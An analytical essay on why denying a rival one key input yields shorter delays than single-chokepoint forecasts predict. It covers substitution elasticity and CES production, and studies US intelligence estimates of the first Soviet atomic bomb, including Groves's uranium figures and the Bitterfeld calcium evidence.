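# Substitution and the overestimated delay: why denying a rival one key input buys less time than forecast

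## How a shortage becomes a delay: fixed limits and substitution

Economic denial is a state's attempt to keep a rival from getting a material, machine or component that the rival needs. Governments have used naval blockades and export controls, bought up foreign supplies and bombed factories to do this. Sometimes they want to weaken an army already in the field, and sometimes they want to delay a rival in acquiring a weapon, an industry or a technology. When the aim is delay, someone has to estimate how long it will last. American estimates of when the Soviet Union would have its first atomic bomb relied on how much uranium ore it could get, and forecasts of Chinese progress in AI often start from the number of advanced chips that Chinese firms can obtain.

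In *Economic Warfare and Sanctions Since 1688*, Broadberry and Harrison look across three centuries and conclude that economic measures raised adversaries' costs and helped to decide wars, but that the effects too often differed from the predictions. A common error is to treat a shortage as a hard limit on what the rival can produce, which leads forecasters to overestimate how long it will last and how much it will hurt.

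A delay is the time between when the rival would have reached its goal without denial and when it reaches that goal under denial. Nobody observes both dates, so every estimate of a delay depends on assumptions about how inputs turn into output.

### The reasoning behind a single-chokepoint estimate

In the simplest account, the rival needs an input X and the denying state controls all or most of it, so the rival's output cannot exceed what its remaining X allows. A forecast based on this reasoning is a single-chokepoint estimate.

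Suppose a weapons program needs 400 tonnes of some metal and has been getting 100 tonnes a year, so it would finish in four years. The denying state then cuts the supply to 25 tonnes a year. A forecaster divides 400 by 25, gets 16 years, and reports a 12-year delay.

The figure of 16 years assumes that every unit of output needs the same fixed amount of metal. The program may "need" the metal in the weaker sense that it can produce nothing without it, but that doesn't imply a fixed amount per unit. The mistake is understandable, because the arithmetic is short and X is usually something an analyst can count. Mines, ships and customs declarations leave traces, while a rival's readiness to spend more money or redesign its product leaves very few.

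### Liebig's law and fixed proportions

The best-known statement of the stronger claim is Liebig's law of the minimum, from agricultural chemistry. It holds that the nutrient that is scarcest relative to the plant's needs determines a crop's growth, and that adding more of the other nutrients does not increase growth. Teachers often illustrate the law with a barrel that has uneven staves and holds water only up to the shortest one.

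The German chemist Justus von Liebig set out the law in three parts in 1855, which *On the Origin of the Theory of Mineral Nutrition of Plants* (van der Ploeg, Böhm and Kirkham, 1999) reproduces. First, soil that lacks a necessary constituent is barren for crops that cannot live without it. Second, under equal atmospheric conditions, yields rise in direct proportion to the mineral nutrients in the manure. Third, if the soil is already rich in those nutrients, adding more does not raise the yield. Carl Sprengel had made the central point in 1828, when he wrote that a plant that needs 12 substances will not grow if one is missing and will grow poorly if one falls short. Van der Ploeg and colleagues therefore propose calling it the Sprengel-Liebig law.

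The economic counterpart is production in fixed proportions. A bicycle takes one frame and two wheels, so a workshop with ten frames and a hundred wheels can make only ten bicycles. Economists call this Leontief production after Wassily Leontief, whose input-output tables record how much of each input an industry uses per unit of its product. If X is the supply of one input and Z the supply of everything else, each measured as a multiple of its normal level, then output Y is the smaller of the two, or Y = min(X, Z). A single-chokepoint estimate applies this formula, explicitly or implicitly.

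Mançur Olson, an American economist who studied bombing and blockade early in his career, thought that wartime planners had gone wrong by choosing bombing targets with models that held input ratios constant, as Harrison (2022) recounts in *Economic warfare and Mançur Olson*. Such models rule out substitution in advance, so the loss of any one "essential" commodity looks crippling whether or not the commodity can be replaced.

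Liebig's law of the minimum is only a rough approximation, even for plants. In *Finding Liebig's law of the minimum*, Tang and Riley (2021) compared it with two other growth formulas on eight sets of measurements. Two sets came from algae grown on varying amounts of phosphorus and vitamin B12, and the other six came from three plant species grown in pots with varying nitrogen and phosphorus. All three formulas fitted the algae data about equally well, but the law fitted the plant data badly while the other two formulas fitted them well. Tang and Riley explain that using the law to compute growth from nutrient uptake fixes the organism's chemical composition, which leaves no room for adaptation.

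The law is most accurate when an input is severely scarce. *Non-Redfield, nutrient synergy and flexible internal elemental stoichiometry in a marine bacterium* found that the growth of *Phaeobacter inhibens* matched the law only when ammonium was scarce enough to strongly limit growth. At higher ammonium concentrations, the bacteria mostly grew more than the law predicted.

Liebig himself made a cruder mistake when he named the wrong scarce input. Around 1850 he vehemently denied that farmers needed nitrogen fertilizer, which Sprengel had recommended. *Use and Misuse of Nitrogen in Agriculture* (van der Ploeg, Schweigert and Bachmann, 2001) points out that Sprengel was right. A state that controls the wrong input will not delay its rival at all, however hard it is to substitute one input for another.

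### The elasticity of substitution

A range of cases lies between the bicycle workshop and a world in which any input can replace any other. Economists place a case on that range by its elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). This is the percentage change in the ratio in which producers use two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. If X becomes one percent more expensive relative to Z and producers respond by using half a percent less X per unit of Z, then σ is 0.5.

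John Hicks published the idea of the elasticity of substitution in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), and Joan Robinson reached it independently, as García Molina (2005) records in *Capital theory and the origins of the elasticity of substitution (1932–35)*. Hicks introduces the term in the chapter "Distribution and Economic Progress", where he describes it as a measure of "the ease with which the varying factor can be substituted for others". The elasticity is zero if a unit of product always takes the same quantity of the factor (fixed proportions), and infinite if the factors are, for practical purposes, identical.

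A formula with σ built in came later. Biddle's history of it, *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020), traces its introduction to economics to Arrow, Chenery, Minhas and Solow (1961), in *Capital-labor substitution and economic efficiency*. (CES stands for constant elasticity of substitution.) For two inputs it reads:

Y = [aX^ρ + (1−a)Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with σ = 1/(1−ρ)

- Y is output, as a multiple of its normal level.
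- X is the supply of the denied input and Z the supply of everything else, again as multiples of normal.
- a is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight of X. At normal supplies, if each input earns what it adds to output, a is the share of X in total cost.
- ρ (rho) is a number no greater than 1 that fixes how easily one input stands in for the other.

The formula implies that σ equals 1/(1−ρ). One more unit of X adds (a/(1−a))·(X/Z)^(ρ−1) times as much output as one more unit of Z. A producer who wants the most output for its money adjusts the mix until that ratio equals the price of X divided by the price of Z. X/Z is then proportional to the price ratio raised to the power −1/(1−ρ), so a one percent rise in the relative price of X lowers X/Z by 1/(1−ρ) percent, and this percentage is σ.

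A government under embargo may have no market price for the input it lacks. The reasoning still holds if "price" means how much of everything else the government would give up for one more tonne of that input.

When ρ = 1, the inputs add up and σ is infinite. As ρ approaches 0, σ approaches 1 and the formula approaches the Cobb-Douglas function, X^a·Z^(1−a). As ρ falls toward minus infinity, σ approaches 0 and the formula approaches min(X, Z). The additive formula that Tang and Riley tested on their plants has the same algebraic form as the case ρ = −1, where σ is 0.5, apart from a constant term.

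These are all different kinds of weighted average of X and Z, and an average cannot be lower than the smaller of the two. So for any given X and Z, the fixed-proportions figure is the lowest output the formula can produce. A forecaster who measures the remaining supply correctly but assumes fixed proportions can err only by overestimating how long the job will take. An underestimate must have another cause, such as overestimating the rival's stocks or missing a second shortage.

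### An illustrative example

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A rival pursues a goal that takes 4 years at normal output, Y = 1. The weight a is 0.5. Denial cuts X to 0.25, a quarter of normal, while Z stays at 1. The goal takes 4/Y years.

At σ = 0.5, ρ is −1, and X^ρ is 1/0.25, or 4. The bracket is then 0.5·4 + 0.5·1 = 2.5, and raising it to the power −1 gives an output of 0.40, so the goal takes 10 years. The table gives the same calculation for other values of σ, first with Z unchanged and then for a rival that raises Z fourfold by using four times the labor, money and equipment.

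| σ | Output, Z = 1 | Years to goal | Output, Z = 4 | Years to goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 16 | 0.25 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 10 | 0.47 | 8.5 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 8 | 1.00 | 4 |
| 2 | 0.56 | about 7.1 | 1.56 | about 2.6 |

With Z unchanged, a modest capacity for substitution (σ = 0.5 instead of 0) cuts the forecast delay from 12 years to 6. Raising σ from 1 to 2 shortens the delay by less than a year. Most of the error in the estimate therefore comes from assuming that no substitution is possible, and being unsure whether σ is 1 or 2 matters less than leaving that assumption unexamined.

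Extra effort makes a larger difference if σ is not too low. At σ = 0, the additional labor and money are wasted because they cannot replace X. At σ = 1, quadrupling the effort exactly offsets losing three quarters of X.

At σ = 2 the rival finishes in 2.6 years, sooner than the original 4, but this doesn't show that denial sped it up, because the delay depends on what the rival would have done without denial. If it would have quadrupled its effort anyway, it would have finished in about 1.8 years at σ = 2, so denial delayed it by about 0.8 years. At σ = 1 it would have finished in 2 years instead of 4, a delay of 2 years where the table seems to show none. The original 4-year schedule is the right baseline only if denial provoked the extra effort.

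To get the extra Z, the rival has to take engineers, electricity and money away from other work. Harrison summarizes Olson as arguing that the victim of a blockade pays the cost of adapting, which is generally less than the cost of stopping everything that depended on the lost supply. A denial can thus be expensive for the rival even if it doesn't delay the program much.

The delay also depends on the weight a, which a fixed-proportions estimate ignores. Suppose X accounts for only 5 percent of cost, so that a = 0.05. At σ = 0.5, losing three quarters of X now stretches the job from 4 years to 4.6. A single-chokepoint estimate is still 16 years, because it assumes that the scarcest input limits output, however small its share of cost.

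### How far more effort can go

When σ is below 1, output has a ceiling no matter how much Z the rival adds. In that case ρ is negative, so Z^ρ shrinks toward zero as Z grows, leaving only the X term in the bracket. Output then approaches a^(1/ρ)·X. At σ = 0.5 and a = 0.5, this limit is X/0.5, or 0.50 in the example, which is twice the fixed-proportions figure. Even with unlimited labor and money, the rival would need at least 8 years to reach the goal.

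Output near such a ceiling is proportional to the remaining X, as in the law of the minimum, but at a higher level. The single-chokepoint argument is right that the denied input can limit output, but the forecaster has underestimated that limit.

The size of the underestimate depends heavily on σ. With a = 0.5, the ceiling is about 1.26 times the fixed-proportions figure at σ = 0.25, twice that figure at σ = 0.5, four times at σ = 2/3 and 16 times at σ = 0.8. In the example, the rival has lost three quarters of X, so the ceiling must be four times the fixed-proportions figure to equal normal output. Below σ = 2/3, therefore, no increase in Z can bring the program back to its old pace. At σ = 0.8 it can, but Z has to rise to about 8.5 times its normal level, compared with four times at σ = 1 and 2.25 times at σ = 2.

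When σ is 1 or more, the ceiling disappears, and enough Z will make up for any partial loss of X. But if the rival loses all of X, output is zero unless σ is above 1, and even then progress is slow. At σ = 2, with no X and Z unchanged, reaching the goal takes 16 years.

The delay therefore depends heavily on how much of X is cut off. If denial removes only a tenth of X, the delay is about 0.44 years under fixed proportions and 0.21 or 0.22 years for every other σ in the table, so it hardly matters which of those other values is right. If denial removes 99 percent, the times with Z unchanged are 400 years at σ = 0, 202 at σ = 0.5, 40 at σ = 1 and about 13 at σ = 2. An argument about substitution that holds for a leaky embargo may therefore fail for a tight one. Olson thought so too. According to Harrison, he believed that cutting a supply line was ineffective mainly when the victim was rich,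 so that each commodity had many inessential uses, and when enough of the commodity still got through to cover the essential ones.

The formula probably underestimates the delay from very deep cuts. It holds σ constant however little X remains, but a real producer makes the easy replacements first. Hicks expected σ to fall as an economy without new inventions used up its better opportunities for substitution.

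The rival's spending offers some evidence of whether σ is above or below 1. If σ is below 1, the denied input takes a growing share of total cost as it becomes scarcer, because its price rises faster than its quantity falls. In the example, its share rises from 50 to 80 percent at σ = 0.5 but falls to a third at σ = 2. Hicks applied this logic to British incomes between 1880 and 1913. Property's share of home-produced income had fallen from about 34 to 31 percent while capital, he presumed, grew faster than labor, so he inferred that σ was rather less than 1. He called the exercise largely guesswork. It also concerned labor and property across a whole economy, and a particular alloy or machine tool may be far harder to replace than capital in general.

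### Why years allow more than weeks

σ is not a constant of nature like a boiling point. Over a few weeks a factory has the machines, the trained staff and the product design that it has, and these fix most of its input ratios. Over a few years the owners replace all of them. So σ is usually low just after a supply stops and higher later, a distinction that mattered a good deal to estimates of what Germany would lose without Russian gas in 2022.

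How long substitution takes depends on its form. Hicks lists three forms: producers make more of the goods that need little of the expensive input, they adopt known methods that were not profitable before, and they search for new methods.

A country can shift an input away from its less important uses almost at once, by order or by rationing. According to Harrison, Britain relied on foreign sources for nearly two thirds of its calories before the Second World War, and by 1942 its food imports were running at half the rate of the war's first nine months. A single-chokepoint estimate would have put the loss at roughly a third of all calories. Yet consumption per person stayed essentially constant, although home production replaced only part of the missing imports and bread and potatoes were not rationed. Olson argued that only some uses of a good are necessities, and that a rich country has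 many other uses it can give up. Poorer countries that entered the war close to self-sufficient sometimes failed to feed their people, which suggests that σ depends on the economy as well as on the material.

Known methods that had been rejected on cost take longer, because someone has to build the plant. Engineers already understand the process, and the old cost comparison no longer matters once the cheap input is gone. The remaining delay is construction time, or the ramp-up, when the rival has committed to a workaround but does not yet get full output from it.

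New methods take longest and are the hardest to forecast. Hicks held that a change in relative prices spurs inventions that save whatever has become expensive, and that where invention is very active, σ will be high and stay high. He also noted that some of these inventions would have been profitable even at the old prices, had anyone known of them. He thought such inventions were uncommon, and most likely in industries that had long kept to conservative methods. They are the worst outcome for a denying state, because the rival keeps the better method after the embargo ends.

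Putting the stages of the invented example in sequence changes the estimate again. In the first year the rival can substitute nothing and produces 0.25. For the next two years it reaches σ = 0.5 with no extra effort and produces 0.40 a year. From the fourth year, new plant gives it σ = 1 and a fourfold Z, and output returns to 1. After three years it has done 1.05 years' worth of normal work and has 2.95 left, so it finishes just before the end of year six. The delay is a little under 2 years, compared with 12 in the single-chokepoint estimate. Because output does fall by three quarters in the first year, judging the denial by that year alone would seem to confirm the 12-year estimate.

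Hicks's theory is less useful for those twelve months than for the later years, because it compares an economy in equilibrium before a change with the same economy in equilibrium after it. Hicks admitted that this was a grave weakness, and that comparing two years close together would need large qualifications.

Time also works against the rival, because the stocks that cushion the first months run out and each further round of savings is harder to find than the last. In *Economic Warfare* (2023), a study of the two world wars, Harrison concludes that modern economies are resilient under attack and that economic warfare acts slowly but is eventually powerful. He places it within wars of attrition, where it works together with military force. A country's σ can rise while its stock shrinks, and which effect is stronger depends on how much of the input still arrives and on whether the denying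 state keeps closing workarounds as they appear.

### Poorer grades of the same input

Often the nearest substitute for X is a lower grade of X, though the labels X and Z suggest a different input, such as labor for metal or plastic for rubber. A rival cut off from rich ore can mine poor ore, and one that cannot buy the best machines can buy more of the second-best. Analysts easily miss this because they tend to define the denied input by the grade they control.

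Analysts can avoid this problem by measuring an input by the useful work it does, its quality-adjusted quantity. A tonne of ore that is 10 percent metal contains 100 kilograms of metal, while a tonne at 0.1 percent contains one kilogram. Before processing losses, a hundred tonnes of the poorer ore are therefore equivalent to one tonne of the richer ore. An analyst who counts only the richer ore may report that three quarters of the supply is gone when the loss of metal is much smaller.

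This affects the estimate even when production requires inputs in fixed proportions. Suppose the rival in the example replaces every unit of X it has lost with a unit that does half as much work. Its quality-adjusted supply is then 0.25 plus half of 0.75, or 0.625. With σ at zero between X and everything else, the goal now takes 6.4 years instead of 16. A forecaster who correctly assumes that nothing replaces the metal, but ignores these weaker units, would overstate the delay by almost ten years.

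A hundred tonnes of poor ore need far more digging, crushing and chemical treatment than one tonne of rich ore, so the rival must use extra Z to get its extra X, and the mines and mills take time to build. How many poor units it takes to replace a good one also depends on the task. Volume can replace quality when the useful work of many poor units adds up, as when ten slow trucks carry the load of one fast truck. But some tasks need a certain quality in each single unit, just as ten short ladders do not reach as high as one long ladder. For those tasks, only the good units should be counted in X.

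## The uranium estimates of the first Soviet bomb, 1945–1949

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the CIA had circulated a report that still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes the Soviet shortage of rich uranium ore as one of the main reasons CIA analysts expected a slow program. The bomb used plutonium, which reactors make from uranium, so the Soviet Union could not have built it without uranium.

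However, the analysts forecast the date of the first bomb, not the delay that scarce ore would cause. Their forecast also depended on their opinions of Soviet engineers, factories and spies, so uranium may explain only part of the error of almost four years.

### The Combined Development Trust and Groves's letter

The Combined Development Trust was the Anglo-American body through which the two governments took control of uranium outside the United States. Most of its ore came from the Belgian Congo. Before the war uranium had served mainly as a yellow pigment, so few people had prospected for it and most believed it was rare, as Gordin explains in *How Long Until Armageddon?*

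The Trust's chairman, General Leslie Groves, had directed the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program. On 3 December 1945 he reported the Trust's findings in a letter to Robert Patterson, chairman of the Combined Policy Committee, which oversaw Anglo-American atomic cooperation. The State Department's historians publish the letter under the heading *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945).

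Groves sorted the world's uranium by how soon anyone could use it. The Trust's group of nations controlled 97 percent of the uranium already being produced. Of the large, lower-grade deposits ready for early commercial development, the British Empire controlled 60 percent, in South Africa, and Sweden had the rest. Of the large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more if cost did not matter, the Trust's nations had only 35 percent, in the United States and India, and Russia and Argentina had the other 65 percent.

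The share held by Groves's Trust fell from 97 to 60 to 35 percent as the ore got poorer. In the letter, the 97 percent figure covers only the output of countries already mining uranium, though Gordin applies it to all the world's known uranium.

Groves thought Russia, and possibly Sweden, were the only outside countries with the resources and industrial power to challenge the Trust in the near future. But he discounted the Russian ores, writing that they were far inferior and in all probability would not become available "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

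The Soviets could make up for a lack of high-grade ore by mining much more low-grade ore. Steury defines American high-grade ore as 50 percent uranium or more, and puts much of the Soviet ore at as little as 1 to 2 percent. Before processing losses, 200 tons of uranium would require 400 tons of 50 percent ore or between 10,000 and 20,000 tons of the Soviet ore. The extra mining and chemical treatment would deter any company that had to sell uranium at a profit, but Joseph Stalin did not have to make one. Gordin argues that the forecasters had not counted on a ruler who could push an impoverished economy toward the bomb while his geologists searched Central Asia for ore. Steury, relying on a 1997 study by Charles Ziegler, writes that the Soviets were already exploiting usable deposits in the Urals by 1946. Western analysts had no direct evidence that these deposits existed.

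Groves also assumed that an atomic project needs a working stock of at least 100 tons of uranium and thorium. If so, a rival's ability to start a project depends less on the Trust's 97 percent share of world output than on whether the rival can find 100 tons somewhere, and the letter does not estimate Soviet supply in tons. Groves did warn Patterson that the Trust could never control all the world's uranium, that new discoveries were not improbable in China, Manchuria and Portuguese West Africa, and that all his figures were rough.

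### The forecasts from 1946 to 1949

The first coordinated American estimate of the Soviet bomb, dated 31 October 1946, was one paragraph in a wider survey of Soviet weapons. It came from the Office of Reports and Estimates, part of the organization that became the CIA the following year. The office expected a bomb between 1950 and 1953 and a stockpile by 1956, but called any such projection "at best educated guesswork".

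| Date of estimate | Produced by | Earliest date | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | Office of Reports and Estimates | 1950 | between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | American atomic intelligence analysts | January 1950 | none given |
| December 1947 | CIA | 1951 | none given, but "doubtful" before 1953 |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| July 1948 | British Joint Intelligence Committee | none given | January 1951 |
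| July 1949 | American interagency committee | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |
| August 1949 | CIA | mid-1950 | mid-1953 |

The test came about ten months before the CIA's earliest date and almost four years before its most probable one. Steury observes that the American estimates became more precise but less accurate over time. He suspects that confidence in export controls pushed the predicted date toward 1953. The United States had restricted equipment that might help process uranium since April 1946, and according to a March 1948 report, Soviet atomic plants were running close to capacity because they lacked laboratory and experimental equipment.

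The British forecast relied on uranium more openly than the others did. Steury says that the Joint Intelligence Committee based it primarily on the limited supply of weapons-grade uranium, and it was wrong by about 16 months. The CIA's most probable date was wrong by much more, so giving great weight to uranium did not necessarily lead to a forecast of 1953.

In July 1948 American analysts raised their estimate of Soviet uranium ore reserves. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), a memorandum to President Truman, attributed the change to geological consultants, further reading and reports from the field. The analysts therefore raised the number of bombs they expected, but they did not move the expected date of the first bomb earlier. They now estimated that the Soviet Union would have at most 20 bombs by 1955 if it completed the first in 1953, or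 at most 50 if it did so in 1950.

Over the next year the estimate of Soviet uranium stocks rose again, and by more, but the most probable date for the first bomb remained mid-1953. In June 1947 the analysts had credited the Soviets with 514 tons of uranium oxide. By July 1949, a State Department note on the latest interagency estimate gave 1,325 tons as the most probable figure, more than two and a half times the 1947 figure, and 2,150 tons as the maximum. On 24 August the CIA added that the Soviets were developing "various means" of exploiting low-grade ores, on a scale that it could not estimate.

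CIA analysts repeated the mid-1953 forecast in a paper of 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test and three days before Truman announced it (Burr 2009).

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

While some analysts worked from geology, others had found a way to estimate Soviet uranium from a material used to process it. In December 1946 a chemical engineer came forward in Berlin and reported that the former I. G. Farben plant at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, had begun making 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day. Trucks took the calcium away every afternoon for shipment to the Soviet Union. Lowenhaupt, who belonged to the small American team that pursued the lead, tells the story in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*.

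Calcium strips the oxygen or fluorine from uranium compounds and leaves uranium metal. The Auergesellschaft company in Berlin had used calcium to make the metal for Germany's wartime atomic project. Nikolaus Riehl, who led that work, had since gone to the Soviet Union with his research team.

By mid-January 1947 the team had confirmed the report and learned that the order was for 30 tons a month of calcium, distilled for purity, which was more than it had first heard. The team then looked for a non-atomic use that would explain the order. During the war Bitterfeld had made about 5 tons a month of less pure calcium for clearing gases out of radio tubes, and about 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railroad bearings. American firms made 3 to 5 tons of calcium metal a year for non-atomic uses. None of these uses required 30 tons a month of distilled metal.

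Frank Spedding, a uranium metallurgist at the Ames Laboratory in Iowa, explained that a reactor builder needs calcium almost free of boron and some other elements, because traces of them absorb neutrons and can stop a chain reaction. When Spedding analyzed samples of distilled calcium from Bitterfeld in late 1947, he found them quite adequate by American atomic standards.

The analysts also used the weight of calcium to estimate uranium production. Two atoms of calcium free one atom of uranium from its fluoride, so by atomic weight a ton of calcium can yield almost three tons of uranium at best. Allowing for waste, the analysts assumed about two tons. At that rate, 30 tons of calcium a month could produce as much as 60 tons of uranium metal a month, or about 700 tons a year.

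They also had a good idea where the Soviets were making the metal. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist whom the Soviets had flown to Moscow for a job interview, reported after fleeing west that Riehl was producing uranium on an industrial scale at Elektrostal, a town about 40 miles from the capital. According to Lowenhaupt's *On the Soviet Nuclear Scent*, British intelligence had learned in 1946 that a ten-ton freight car of uranium ore left the Jáchymov district of Czechoslovakia for Elektrostal every ten days. Shipping papers showed that three rail cars of calcium left Bitterfeld for the same town on 26 July 1947.

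The analysts had reached their main conclusion in a summary report of 1 June 1947, a few weeks before those papers turned up. They wrote that the calcium appeared to point to two plutonium-producing reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But the ore figures were 514 tons of oxide already available and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, and the analysts found that such reserves could not support a project of that size. They kept the ore figures and doubted the reactor estimate. They concluded that the Soviet program was not going well and had probably produced too little metal for anything beyond a very small pilot reactor.

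An order for calcium is evidence only of a plan to make uranium, and a Soviet ministry might well have ordered more than it could use. But the analysts could also have concluded that the Soviets knew of ore that Western geologists did not. Lowenhaupt writes that nobody considered this possibility at all, and he calls the attitude "hubris". Steury adds that the calcium reports were timely, detailed and supported by wartime aerial photographs of the plant, while the ore figures came from prewar geological surveys. He suggests that analysts with scientific training were used to hard data and may have distrusted agents' reports.

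The two estimates still differed two years later. By mid-1949 the Soviets had accumulated about 680 tons of distilled calcium, which Lowenhaupt says could easily have produced 1,500 tons of uranium metal. The ore estimate was 850 tons probable and 1,320 tons possible. The analysts planned for less uranium than the calcium implied, assuming either a single 250-megawatt graphite reactor or a heavy-water reactor.

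They also overlooked a sign of how large the program might become. Between October 1946 and March 1947, engineers at Bitterfeld drew up plans for calcium works inside the Soviet Union, with a feed plant that could be doubled in size. Lowenhaupt later thought his team should have followed up on the option to double. Distillation at Bitterfeld stopped for about a year from July 1948, which he attributes to the opening of the Soviet plant.

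The Western intelligence officers who planned operations took the calcium more seriously than those who wrote the estimates. In the spring of 1948 British and American officers devised Operation Spanner, a plan to add boron to the Bitterfeld calcium to ruin the uranium made with it. The Americans supplied boron enriched in the isotope that absorbs neutrons, because routine chemical analysis was unlikely to detect the small amounts required. When distillation stopped, a larger dose was needed for the boron to survive a later distillation. The British agent at the plant feared discovery and refused to add it, and the boron eventually went back into storage in the United States.

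### Whether ore limited a first bomb

The June 1947 ore figures can be tested against the analysts' own assumptions about reactors. The common uranium oxide U3O8 is about 85 percent uranium by weight, so 514 tons of it contain roughly 435 tons of uranium. In their later estimates, the analysts assumed that two 250-megawatt reactors would take 200 tons of uranium to load and about 500 tons a year to run.

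On those numbers the Soviets already had more than twice the uranium they needed to load both reactors, so they could have lost half of it in processing and still loaded them. If they had built only one reactor, the stock would have filled it and supplied it for another 16 months. The stock was more than four times the 100 tons that Groves had given as the minimum for an atomic project.

The 2,200 tons in reserves make the June report's conclusion even harder to defend. Stock and reserves together came to about 2,635 tons, enough to load both reactors and run them for almost five years, ignoring losses and assuming miners could extract the ore in time. The analysts had some reason to doubt that the Soviets could sustain two large reactors indefinitely, but the Soviets did not need to do that to build a first bomb.

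A single bomb needs little uranium by comparison. The analysts expected each ton of irradiated uranium to yield 200 to 400 grams of plutonium, so the Nagasaki bomb's plutonium, about 6 kilograms, would require 15 to 30 tons. The builders need far more than that to start a reactor, because it will not run until it holds a large enough load. Scarce ore can delay that start, but once the builders have filled the reactor, more ore does little to bring the first bomb closer.

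The size of an arsenal depends on the uranium supply, because the amount of plutonium grows with the amount of uranium that passes through the reactors. The American estimates reflected this. The CIA's 1948 revision changed the estimated number of bombs but not the estimated date of the first one. In a State Department note of July 1949, R. Gordon Arneson based his estimate of the 1957 stockpile on the uranium supply. He expected the mines then in use to be exhausted by that year, after yielding about 2,500 tons of metal in total.

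The analysts allowed for substitution even when forecasting how large the arsenal would be in 1957. Arneson explained that a reactor operator can get more plutonium from each ton of uranium by leaving it in longer, at some extra risk, as the Americans had recently begun to do. He thought the Soviets' short supply would make them more willing to take that risk, so the estimate assumed they would get twice as much plutonium per ton as American reactors had so far. Without that assumption, the maximum stockpile would fall by as much as half. In 1947, however, the analysts had used the ore figures to dismiss evidence of a large program.

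The shortage of ore probably did delay the Soviets somewhat. Gordin believes that the Trust's control of uranium significantly hampered their project, and he lists the shortage among the factors that slowed it most. The CIA's 1948 memorandum also reported that the highest Soviet authority had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. But these difficulties did not last long enough to justify forecasting the first bomb for 1953. After the test, the CIA inferred in *ESTIMATE OF STATUS OF ATOMIC WARFARE IN THE USSR (Category No. 5)* (1949) that at least one production reactor must have been running since about October 1948.

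### Machle's memorandum and the other explanations

On 29 September 1949 Willard Machle, the CIA's assistant director for scientific intelligence, wrote to the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, about the "almost total failure of conventional intelligence" in estimating the Soviet bomb. He used "conventional intelligence" to mean estimates of the Soviet Union's domestic uranium based entirely on geological reasoning. Steury interprets this as a complaint that the agency had collected useful information but failed to put it together.

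Machle's account fits the Bitterfeld episode well, but it does not fully explain the late forecast. By July 1949 the interagency committee estimated that the Soviets were obtaining 570 to 850 tons of oxide a year, more than four fifths of it from outside the Soviet Union, mainly from Saxony and Czechoslovakia. This estimate, which included foreign ore, was much larger than the one Machle criticized, yet the committee still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first bomb. The agency had also paid little attention to the subject. Steury found that none of the roughly 80 estimates the Office of Reports and Estimates wrote between 1946 and 1949 was devoted to the Soviet bomb.

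Hillenkoetter defended the agency before Congress in October by saying it had been wrong by only a few months. That is roughly accurate for the earliest estimated date, but he left out the most probable date, which Senator Brian McMahon read aloud at the same hearing.

Groves's forecasts were longer than the CIA's. In September 1945 he estimated that the Soviets would need 3 years for the science and 5 for the industrial problems if they made a major effort, or 7 to 10 in all at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need 5 to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would take 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. According to Gordin, he justified these figures in public by citing the backward, war-damaged Soviet economy and his low opinion of Soviet engineers and scientists, not a lack of uranium.

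American industrialists had encouraged Groves to expect a long delay, as Houghton (2014) recounts in *(W)Archives*. An executive at DuPont, which had built the plutonium works at Hanford, told him that the Soviets would not live long enough to build such a plant, even with the blueprints. DuPont's president thought it would take them at least four or five years if they had the basic plans. A vice president of Union Carbide estimated that, without American knowledge, the Soviets would need ten years or more to build a gaseous diffusion plant, which separates uranium isotopes. In 1948 Groves told magazine readers that the Soviets could not have built a bomb in under a decade even if the United States had sent them every blueprint in 1945.

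The Trust's monopoly was secret, so Groves could not have cited it in public even if it had influenced him. Gordin notes that people with more access to secret information tended to forecast longer delays. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who published their forecast in 1946, expected another country to need about five years and treated uranium as one factor among several. Insiders may have been more confident because they knew of the monopoly, but they also knew better than anyone how much industry the American bomb had required, and the pattern doesn't show how much either affected their forecasts.

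Espionage helps to explain the error in the earliest date. Soviet agents inside the Manhattan Project had obtained a good deal of technical information, which Burr says saved the Soviets a year or two. Until at least July 1950, the CIA's analysts did not believe the Soviets had gained anything from it. The test came ten months before the earliest date, so a saving of a year or two would more than explain that error, but it would explain at most about half of the error in the most probable date.

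The German specialists are harder to separate from the uranium question. Western intelligence knew by the end of 1945 that the Soviets had gathered well over a hundred German technicians for atomic work, and Riehl later received a Stalin Prize for his part in the bomb. Steury says that the analysts thought the lack of rich ore canceled out whatever the Soviets gained from the Germans or from espionage. If he is right, the ore figures not only affected the forecast date directly but also led the analysts to discount every other kind of evidence, because they assumed that no other gain could speed up the bomb while rich ore was scarce.

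Steury also blames the American timetable, which the analysts used as a template, because he thinks it did not fit the Soviet program. It was a better guide to the earliest date than he allows. The first American reactor ran on 2 December 1942, and the first American bomb exploded on 16 July 1945, about two years and seven and a half months later. Adding that interval to 1 June 1947, the date of the report that the Soviets had a pilot reactor at best, gives mid-January 1950, the month the analysts named as the "absolute lower limit".

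The analysts had the wrong starting point. As they learned later, the first Soviet research reactor had begun to run on Christmas Day 1946. Adding the American interval to that date gives 8 August 1949, three weeks before the actual test. Some of this agreement must be luck, since the Soviets had spies and German help that the Americans lacked, but a poorer industry. Still, it suggests that the analysts' earliest date for a Soviet bomb was too late mainly because they did not know how far the Soviets had already come.

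Lowenhaupt's account suggests a different explanation for the three years between the earliest and the most probable date. He says that his team's engineers first worked out the minimum time for a job and then judged how far it was likely to slip. Poor ore, export controls and doubts about Soviet industry were reasons to expect slippage. The estimates do not show how many months the analysts added for each, so the share due to uranium is unknown.

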